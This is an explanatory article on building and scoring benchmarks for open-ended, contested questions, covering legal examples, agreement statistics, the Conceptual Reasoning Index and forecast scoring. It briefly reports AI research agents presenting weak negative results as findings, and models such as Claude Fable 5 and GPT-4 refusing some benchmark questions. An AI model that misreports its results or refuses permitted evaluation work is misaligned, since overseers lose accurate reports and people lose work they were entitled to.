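# How to build benchmarks for open-ended questions where correctness is a matter of judgement

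## What makes an answer hard to grade

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a way of scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks use a program to score answers by comparing a multiple-choice letter with a key, running submitted code against tests, or checking a number. This works when someone can specify a right answer in advance. Nobody can do that for much of what people want from AI systems, such as legal advice, a treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses, a business strategy, or an opinion on whether a research idea is worth a year of work. Such questions may have several good answers, and the people most qualified to choose between them often disagree.

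A benchmark for these questions needs a way to judge answers instead of an answer key. Examiners and psychologists worked on parts of this problem long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### One clause, three courts

Suppose a benchmark contains this question. A recruitment firm's contract bars an employee from being "concerned or interested in" a competing business for six months after leaving. The employee leaves and wants to join a competitor. Is the clause enforceable?

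The facts come from the UK Supreme Court case *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019), which three courts decided in three different ways. The High Court thought "interested" did not cover owning a few shares in a competitor, so it granted the firm an injunction keeping Ms Tillman out of the new job. The Court of Appeal thought the word did cover this, which made the clause unreasonably wide, and it held the whole clause void rather than cut the word out. The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal about the word's meaning, but it cut "or interested" and enforced the rest.

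Matching strings is an unreliable way to grade such answers. "Void as drafted, but a court will strike two words and enforce what remains" is the Supreme Court's answer, but it contains both verdicts. "Enforceable, because 'interested' does not cover shareholdings" has the right outcome, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reason. Looser forms of matching do little better. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, cites a study of legal summaries in which ROUGE correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21.

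Giving the grader the Supreme Court's reasoning as a reference helps, but it ties the grader to one line of reasoning. A lawyer who answered "void" in 2018 was stating the law as the Court of Appeal had recently decided it. Today the decisive test is whether removing the words would cause a major change in the overall effect of the restraints, and two competent lawyers could apply that test to a slightly different contract and disagree. Nagl describes a benchmark of German case solutions in which an AI grader, working from a reference solution, disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that the writer had reached by different reasoning.

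The remaining option is to ask an expert, but qualified experts can disagree. In 2017, a benchmark builder would have recorded "enforceable" after consulting the High Court judge but "void" after consulting the Court of Appeal.

### Five different difficulties

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Open-ended questions can lack any of these properties.

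*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. The paper's examples include spotting a bus in a photograph, which hardly anyone gets wrong even though few people can state the rule they use. *Benchmarking Real Work* uses "fuzzy" slightly differently, for tasks that are hard to evaluate either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether the work has met it. Both definitions group together several problems that need different solutions.

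Some answers are hard to grade only because checking them takes a lot of expert time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' own authors to review what the agents produced. Reviews that thorough take experts days, which is why the study covers only two papers, though a bigger budget would pay for more reviews. The reviewers reached clear verdicts, giving overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

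In other cases, experts may agree that more than one answer is acceptable. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A defensible answer with thin arguments can still earn a lower mark than a strong one. A benchmark also needs to separate whether an answer is defensible from how well it is argued. A soundly argued answer that differs from the reference is a defensible alternative, and a benchmark that marks it down for differing is measuring conformity to the reference.

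Grading is even harder when experts disagree about what makes an answer good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers separately. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Some of that disagreement comes from haste and poor matching of reviewers to papers, and the experiments cannot separate those causes from a real difference in standards. A larger panel would give a steadier average either way, but if standards do differ, the average may not match any member's view.

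Feedback can also come late. The Supreme Court ruled in July 2019, more than two years after the injunction and long after the six months had run out. A strategy memo that nobody can assess today may be easy to assess in half a year, when its predictions have come true or failed. Some questions never get such feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, a number either goes up or doesn't. In the second, normal science, people check claims with experiments and proofs. In the third, conceptual research, they have to rely on "just thinking about it". Philosophy and futurism are standard examples of the third kind, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus there much weaker. Conceptual reasoning in this sense must rest on argument because no practical experiment or proof can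 settle the question.

Finally, the graders may all be wrong in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed light travelled through. A panel of physicists in 1880 would have graded an essay on the aether confidently and in close agreement.

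A small trial often shows why answers are hard to grade. Two experts grade the same ten answers, with a week to do it so that neither has to rush. If their marks agree, the difficulty was probably the time that careful grading takes. If they prefer different answers but each accepts the other's choice as sound, the question has several defensible answers. If each thinks the other is accepting bad answers, they hold different standards. The trial cannot detect problems that both experts miss, because their marks would agree in that case too.

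### Terms, and three ways to measure agreement

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with whatever the grader uses to grade it. The contract question might come with a reference answer, which is an answer written by an expert. Or it might come with a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points. The rubric might give two points for seeing that "interested" covers shareholdings, two for asking whether the words can be deleted without any rewriting, and three for weighing how deleting them would affect the other restraints. A model grader is a language model that grades answers. Papers also call it an LLM judge (for "large language model") or an autograder.

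Reliability is how consistent a score is across graders, runs and occasions. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality that the builder wants to measure. A score can easily be reliable without being valid. A program that awarded marks by the page would be perfectly reliable but have almost no validity. Human examiners tend to have similar biases. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

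Discrimination is how well an item or a test separates stronger answers or systems from weaker ones. The simplest index for an item is the share of strong systems that pass it minus the share of weak systems that do. If nine of ten strong systems pass and three of ten weak ones do, the index is 0.6. An item that every system passes has an index of zero, even if the question is deep.

Reliability between graders needs a number. The obvious one is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. If they mark 100 answers pass or fail and match on 90, agreement is 90%. Whether that is any good depends on how many answers they pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

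κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For chance agreement, multiply the two graders' pass rates, multiply their fail rates, and add the results. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than luck. Here are two invented sets of 100 answers:

| | Half the answers are bad | Few answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 45 | 90 |
| Both graders fail | 45 | 0 |
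| Only the first passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column each grader passes 95 answers, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The graders' actual agreement is slightly lower, at 90%, and they never agree on which answer is bad. A grader who passes everything would also agree 90% of the time with a careful colleague who fails ten answers in a hundred, and kappa would be zero. A low kappa on a lopsided set doesn't prove that the graders are poor, because the set may hold too few bad answers to tell, so it is best to publish the four counts along with the coefficient.

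Kappa in this form treats verdicts as categories. (A weighted version, common in studies of graders, counts a large gap between two marks as a worse disagreement than a small one.) For marks on a numerical scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

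Suppose one grader gives three answers 4, 6 and 8, and another gives them 7, 9 and 11. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the order and the spacing match. But the answers' average marks (5.5, 7.5 and 9.5) have a variance of 4, the graders' average marks (6 and 9) have a variance of 4.5, and there is no remaining variance. The ICC is therefore 4 / 8.5, or 0.47. If the second grader had been one point more generous instead of three, it would have been 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences between graders and would give 1 in both cases, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Nagl points out that marks that are all three points too high don't affect a ranking but can decide who passes. When 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, the ICC for a single professor was 0.58.

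### Why the problem has become pressing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wei offers an explanation in his "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it needs some way of recognising success.

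Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence on open-ended tasks is the experiment with the two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits. They did all the engineering without human help, but then tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. A second run on one of the papers, with another company's model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own favoured approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Because the experiment measured performance at only one point in time, it supports the claim that a gap existed in the summer of 2026 much better than the claim that the gap is growing. That would need repeated measurements on open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make.

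Coarse grading may explain part of the gap. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models spanning three years three attempts each at reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and scored every attempt against 14 requirements. Graded as pass or fail, almost every attempt fails until GPT-5, when the ability seems to appear at once. The number of requirements met, however, climbs from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so bad that a check could not have distinguished between them, and the task could have been mistaken for an ungradeable one. A correct version of that experiment exists, so the task was always checkable, and it is a guess that research judgement builds up in the same way. Even so, a test needs partial scores to show progress below the passing mark.

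*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks. If so, the best-known trend lines mostly describe the part of the work that can be checked.

### The decisions, in order

Building a test for such questions involves a series of choices, and their order matters because each choice narrows the later ones.

1. What the score is for. Ranking systems tolerates a uniformly harsh grader. Certifying that one system is good enough to advise clients does not.
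2. What form the question takes, and in particular whether it asks for a verdict or for something that experts can score even while they dispute the verdict.
3. Whose judgement sets the standard, how many experts that takes, and what happens to an item on which they split.
4. How graders apply the standard: with a rubric, with a reference answer, or by choosing the better of two answers.
5. For long tasks, whether to grade the final product or the steps that led to it, and how to treat a step that is wrong only because an earlier one was.
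6. Who grades. This comes after the standard because a model grader needs good human judgements to agree with, and without them nobody can say whether it is working.
7. Which items go in, how many, and how many times each system answers them. A builder should fix this before seeing any results.
8. How to check the finished test, using answers whose quality is already known and, where the world eventually supplies them, real outcomes. A test that cannot put a deliberately spoiled answer below the original goes back to the third or fourth decision.

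## Asking something that can be scored when the verdict is contested

Experts who disagree about a verdict can often agree on the answer to a related question. Two philosophers may disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory and still agree that a certain objection to it is weak. A benchmark builder can therefore ask the related question instead, since someone can mark the answers. The test then measures a related skill, so the builder also has to explain why that skill matters for the original question.

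Take the contract clause from *Tillman v Egon Zehnder*, which three courts decided in three different ways. A builder who can't mark "Is the clause enforceable?" could ask any of these questions instead:

| Form | Question about the clause | What settles the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an argument | A lawyer writes that the clause is void. How much damage does this objection do to the lawyer's opinion? | Experts' ratings of the objection |
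| Consistency | How likely is a court to cut the words "or interested"? And, in a separate conversation, how likely is a court to cut them and also grant an injunction? | Logic: the second probability can't be higher than the first |
| Applying a rule | Suppose that one unreasonably wide word makes a whole clause void, and that "interested" is such a word. Can the employer enforce the rest? | Deduction from the rule |
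| Predicting an outcome | (Asked in 2018) Will the Supreme Court enforce the rest of the clause? | The judgment of July 2019 |

The Conceptual Reasoning Index covers all of these forms except prediction (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). It combines three benchmarks into one score: LMCA for judging arguments, ACCoRD for consistency, and DTBench for decision theory problems that have a right answer. The index is meant to measure how well AI systems could help with questions about AI risk that no experiment can settle. Cooper argues that such questions are common in this field because much of the work concerns AI systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent, and because people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

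### Rating arguments: LMCA

LMCA stands for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item pairs a position, from a single sentence to a long essay, with an argument against it. The model rates the argument, and the scorer compares the model's rating with those of human experts. The dataset has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings, on topics including philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI.

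*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an imaginary debate. Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Bob could object that the theory clashes with common intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, or that it runs into trouble when the amount of welfare is infinite. If Alice hasn't addressed these objections, people can see that both are sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. But if she has limited the theory to finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant. This is why LMCA always shows an argument together with the position it attacks.

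Cooper and colleagues say the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence for it comes from the practice of philosophy. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. One of the dataset's own examples shows how these work. The position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

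1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Emery Cooper, who rated most of the dataset, gave these ratings:

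| Dimension | What the expert rates | Weak objection | Strong objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the argument refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the argument says is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0 | 0 |
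| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good the argument is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

An expert can give these ratings without deciding whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". The item is also hard enough that a capable model got it wrong. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, rated the weak objection 0.9 overall and praised it for finding the hidden "ought".

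Multiplying strength by centrality gives the extent to which an argument refutes the whole position, and raters start from this product when choosing the overall rating. The two factors are hard to tell apart. Another item contains a defence of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One of its claims is that voters no longer need to think tactically, and the objection is that they still do. Cooper gave the objection 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

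Only the overall rating counts towards a model's LMCA score. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, defines the score as 100 times the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Pearson correlation ignores constant differences between graders, so a model that rates every argument 0.1 too high is not penalised.

Scoring models by how far their ratings are from the experts' would reward hedging. Suppose the experts rate every argument either 0 or 1, and a model that also answers 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, but the correlation stays the same because the model is no better at telling good arguments from bad. On the 2025 version of the dataset, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would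 have had by giving every argument the average rating.

A model would score 100 only if its ratings rose and fell in exact proportion to the experts' average ratings. The experts' ratings contain some noise, so Cooper and colleagues expect an ideal judge to score about 85, an estimate they base on how closely the experts agree with one another.

### How far to trust the argument ratings

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 arguments have a second rating. More than half of the arguments were therefore rated by only one person.

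Cooper and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that the experts agree with each other much better than models agree with them. They compared ratings on 209 arguments that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated. On a measure that combines the gaps on all the dimensions, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. The experts didn't see each other's ratings before giving their own.

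This is good evidence that the ratings aren't one person's whims, but weaker evidence that philosophers elsewhere would give the same ratings, because the raters shared a rubric and four of the six co-wrote the paper. A benchmark builder who copies the method could test this with little effort by giving the rubric and fifty arguments to a few experts from a different school of thought.

Disagreement about verdicts can also affect the ratings. One position in the dataset is that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The objection is that someone born without legs and someone whose legs the government removes at birth live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave this objection overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The objection relies on an intuition, and readers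 who don't share that intuition will find it weak.

Cooper and colleagues found that such clashes caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant, though they accept that other raters might have produced a different result. In one case, raters who held opposite views about an objection's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the objection was. The evidence supports their conclusion that rating arguments makes grading substantially less subjective but can't make it fully objective.

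Models may also find shortcuts. In the 2025 version, arguments written by language models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore do well by recognising who wrote an argument, which Cooper and colleagues suspect wouldn't be very difficult. Many positions also had only one argument against them, or only bad ones. A builder can reduce the problem by collecting good and bad arguments from every kind of author, and several of varying quality against the same position.

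A further objection is that a good judge of arguments may be bad at producing them, as editors and critics can be. Cooper and colleagues explain that LMCA can test production too. If a position already has three rated arguments against it, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it using the rubric and the three existing arguments with their ratings. These examples show the grader what a good or bad argument against this position looks like. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add this measure to the index, which for now counts only judging.

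How closely the ability to judge arguments goes with the ability to write them remains uncertain. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to study a related gap by measuring a model's conceptual self-consistency, the rate at which its generation and its evaluation agree in their use of a concept. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a grader trained on LMCA ratings, leaves for future work whether training a model to satisfy such a grader would improve the model's own arguments. For now, a high LMCA score is better evidence that a model would make a good reviewer than a good author. A builder who cares about authorship should have each system do both tasks and compare the two rankings.

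The choice of topics also matters, because a model's skill at judging arguments about voting systems may not carry over to arguments about AI. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that only a small minority of the items in an early release were about AI safety or decision theory, although the team planned to raise that share.

### Checking answers against each other: ACCoRD

Some errors can be detected without expert opinion on the subject. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that an AI system will be conscious by 2050 and, in a separate conversation, a 40% probability that an AI system will be conscious and have legal rights by 2050. At least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever the truth about consciousness, because the second outcome can't happen without the first and so can't be more likely. In symbols, P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

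ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) consists of constraints like this one. Every item asks for probabilities or a preference ranking. Related questions go to separate copies of the model, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

Consistency tests are easy to produce in large numbers. *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* describes a way to generate them automatically from hierarchies of concepts. For example, a rule for all surgeons must also apply to cardiac surgeons. Some consistency tests have become too easy. According to *LogiConBench*, which generates networks of logically related statements, leading models already scored above 95% on earlier benchmarks of logical consistency. ACCoRD tests consistency on contested subjects, where the best models were still well short of full consistency in August 2026.

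Language models wrote ACCoRD's nearly 14,000 constraints, which fall into 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4% of the total, and only those count towards the index. The manual check matters because a faulty constraint penalises good answers. For example, a constraint against giving "at least one chatbot is conscious and suffers" a higher probability than "AI systems are conscious" would wrongly penalise a model that takes the latter to be about AI systems in general.

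A builder also has to allow for lucky passes. Two random numbers satisfy P(A) ≥ P(A and B) half the time, so a raw pass rate of 50% on that constraint is no better than chance. The index accounts for this by setting the score for random guessing at zero. A model that answers 50% to everything would always pass that constraint, since the two probabilities may be equal. But it would fail a constraint requiring the probabilities of three options to add up to 100% when exactly one of them must happen. Using several types of constraint makes strategies like this less effective.

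The main weakness of consistency tests is that a reasoner can be consistently wrong. Someone can be 99% sure that the moon landings were faked, 1% sure that they were real, and 98% sure that they were faked and that NASA hid the evidence, without breaking any rule of probability. Cooper and colleagues claim only that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning on those questions by default, and that if it does so across conceptual subjects in general, its conceptual reasoning is lacking. A high consistency score removes one reason for distrust but doesn't show that the answers are good, so a consistency test works better as a supplement to a test of quality than as a replacement for one.

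### Questions with a right answer inside a disputed field: DTBench

A field full of disputes still contains questions with correct answers. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) collects such questions about situations where someone has predicted a model's behaviour or where the model interacts with copies of itself.

Newcomb's problem is the classic case. A clear box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already filled the boxes. Should you take only the closed box, or both?

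Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the closed box contains the $1,000,000.

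No answer key can say which theory is right, but one can say what each theory recommends. It can also settle harder questions, such as how accurate the predictor has to be for evidential decision theory to recommend one box. If p is the predictor's accuracy, then taking one box is better when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which means that p must be above 50.05%. A model that has only memorised "evidential decision theory takes one box" may well get this wrong.

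DTBench scores models only on its 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and don't count towards the score. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Cooper checked the answers independently. Because of this check, the team expects a perfect reasoner to score at or very close to 100%.

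The same approach works in ethics. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations of moral reasoning in AI measure what a model values. They instead tested whether twelve leading models could work out what a moral principle implies in a given situation and set out the steps in between.

Such questions can measure how well a model understands the options, but not how well it chooses between them. A student could get every DTBench question right and still have poor judgement about which decision theory to adopt. Such questions also tend to be easy to train on because they are easy to grade. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the scored questions correctly, which leaves almost no room to tell the best models apart. Guessing yields 40%, so on a scale where guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score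 as 100, the model scored about 97.

### Adding up the index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of the three scores. Because an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA, the highest score anyone can expect is about 91:

| Benchmark | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Contribution to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| DTBench | 20% | 100 | 20 |
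| Index | | | 91 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1 (95% confidence interval). That is about 17 points below the ceiling, although a reader who assumed the ceiling was 100 would think the gap was 26. The top scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues plan to update the scores on the index's website as companies release new models.

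Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5, although it was Anthropic's strongest model on many other benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and another company's Muse Spark 1.2 were in the same position. This suggests that the index measures something beyond general capability. The evidence from Fable 5 is a little harder to interpret because it refused some questions and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers. Refusals also affected older results, with GPT-4 declining to fully answer 18% of the ACCoRD items. Benchmark builders should decide how to score refusals before running the test, because excluding them, counting them as failures and substituting another model's answers can produce different rankings.

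Two models with the same index can also differ widely. Suppose both score 97 on DTBench, but one scores 70 on LMCA and 61 on ACCoRD, and the other scores 60 on LMCA and 91 on ACCoRD. Both have an index of 73.6. The first is the better judge of arguments and the second contradicts itself much less often, so anyone choosing between them for a particular job needs the separate scores.

DTBench now adds nearly the same 19 or 20 points to the score of any model that has mastered it, so differences between such models come almost entirely from LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire benchmarks once models reach the ceiling, add new ones, and perhaps change the weights. After any such change, old and new scores will be comparable only if someone recalculates the old scores with the new formula.

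### Predicting outcomes that will later be known

When a future event will settle a dispute, a benchmark builder can ask for the probability of that event, wait, and then score the answer against what happened. The experts only have to agree on how to tell whether the event took place.

In the index's August 2026 announcement, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year. Experts could argue for a long time about how quickly AI systems are getting better at judging arguments, so a builder could turn this estimate into an item that can be scored: "What is the probability that a model will score at least 80 on LMCA by 12 August 2027?" The item would need to specify the source of the score and what happens if the researchers change or retire the dataset before then.

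A common way to mark such answers is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

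q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.30.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A skilled forecaster who always says 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while an ignorant one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The ignorant forecaster still has a 30% chance of scoring better on any single event. The skilled forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it takes around 84 independent events for the expected gap of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error. Forecasts that depend on the same underlying event, such as ten about one election, provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

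Prediction questions also go out of date. Once the outcome is public, a newer model may have read it during training, and a model with internet access can look it up. The builder therefore has to keep writing new questions and record each system's answers before the outcome is known. Using past events is quicker, but it works only if the builder is confident that the model has no access to the outcome.

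The outcome may also differ from the right answer. A lawyer who predicted in 2018 that the Supreme Court would enforce the rest of the Tillman clause might have understood the law better than the Court of Appeal, or might only have known the judges' habits. Good business strategies sometimes fail because of bad luck. Prediction fits best when people care about the outcome itself, such as whether a treatment works or a product sells.

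Many conceptual questions never have an outcome, or have one only in the distant future. Consistency tests can help score answers to some of them. A builder could ask separate copies of a model how likely a development is by 2027, 2035 and 2060. The probability should never be lower for a later deadline, and anyone can check that today. The 2027 forecast can also be scored against the outcome, which will come soon enough to be worth waiting for.

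## Setting a standard when experts disagree

Benchmark builders can score consistency tests and forecasts without an expert's opinion of the answer, but most open-ended questions require one. When experts disagree, builders need to know how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from real differences of opinion, because adding raters only corrects for mistakes.

### Recruiting, briefing and rating

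The choice of panel determines what the benchmark measures. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends doctors with broad experience of a field over specialists in a narrow part of it. Sometimes the choice depends on the test's purpose. For example, an examiner testing what family doctors know about gynaecology could recruit either family doctors or gynaecologists.

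The briefing should define the points on the scale, include a few marked examples, and say how much background knowledge raters should assume. Cooper and colleagues had trouble with background knowledge in LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments. One position in the dataset is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection to it appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious problems for them. The raters didn't always agree on how heavily those problems should count, and the briefing could have told them in a sentence.

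Raters should then work alone and not see a colleague's marks before giving their own. Nagl cites evidence that graders are drawn towards a mark they have already seen. Hiding who wrote the answer also helps, since marks in the German state law exams differ with the candidate's gender and the origin of their name. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each argument, but the style often made it obvious when a language model had written it.

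Discussion should come after the builder has measured agreement on these first ratings. Cooper and colleagues tested how much discussion changes ratings. Four raters marked 52 arguments, and two others marked some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, where they were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. On the dataset's combined measure of error, the raters' distance from the final average fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 to between 0.058 and 0.069. Large gaps between ratings often came from different readings of a text or from disagreement about how much detail a refutation needs. Nearly all of these gaps shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but three stayed large.

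That is about nine minutes of meeting per argument for each person attending. Having raters recheck their own work takes less time. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. That average includes her own final ratings, which makes the result look better than it is, but it suggests that a second look by the same person catches many slips.

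The builder should keep the first ratings, even if the raters revise them later. Once raters have adjusted their ratings to each other's, the ratings are no longer independent, and the calculation of how many raters a benchmark needs assumes that they are.

### How many raters

Suppose that each mark is the answer's true quality plus the rater's own error. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, measured as an ICC: the share of the variation in marks that comes from quality. Averaging the marks of k raters leaves the variation in quality unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k, as long as the errors are independent. The result is the Spearman–Brown formula:

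reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The 1968 study of 17 US law professors reported both quantities. According to Nagl, the reliability was .58 for one professor and .96 for the mean of all 17. The formula gives

17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96

which matches. Researchers usually calculate both figures from the same estimates of variance, so the match probably confirms the arithmetic and not the assumption that the professors' errors were independent.

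German graders disagree about as much. In one study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. This overstates how far two graders typically differ, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of graders. If the marks for each script follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.8 points, and two graders chosen at random would differ by about 2 points on average. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, three blind reviewers had a single-rater reliability of .63.

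The formula shows what extra raters would add in each case. The first column is an invented example of a task where experts agree much less.

| Raters averaged | Single-rater reliability .30 | US law professors (.58) | BenGER reviewers (.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .58 | .63 |
| 2 | .46 | .73 | .77 |
| 3 | .56 | .81 | .84 |
| 5 | .68 | .87 | .89 |
| 10 | .81 | .93 | .94 |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R, which is k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). For a target of .90 and raters as reliable as the law professors, k is 6.5, so the builder needs seven raters.

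Seven raters per item makes sense if every item needs a trustworthy mark. If the benchmark only has to compare systems by their average score, the money is often better spent on more items. Suppose the builder can afford N ratings and gives each item k of them. The variance of the average score is then

(k × variance between items + variance of rater error) / N

which is smallest when k is 1. But this assumes that new items are cheap to write and that a rater's errors differ from item to item. A single rater with unusual views would push every item in the same direction. A reasonable compromise is to divide most of the items among several raters and have all of them mark a shared set of fifty or so, which provides the estimate of r.

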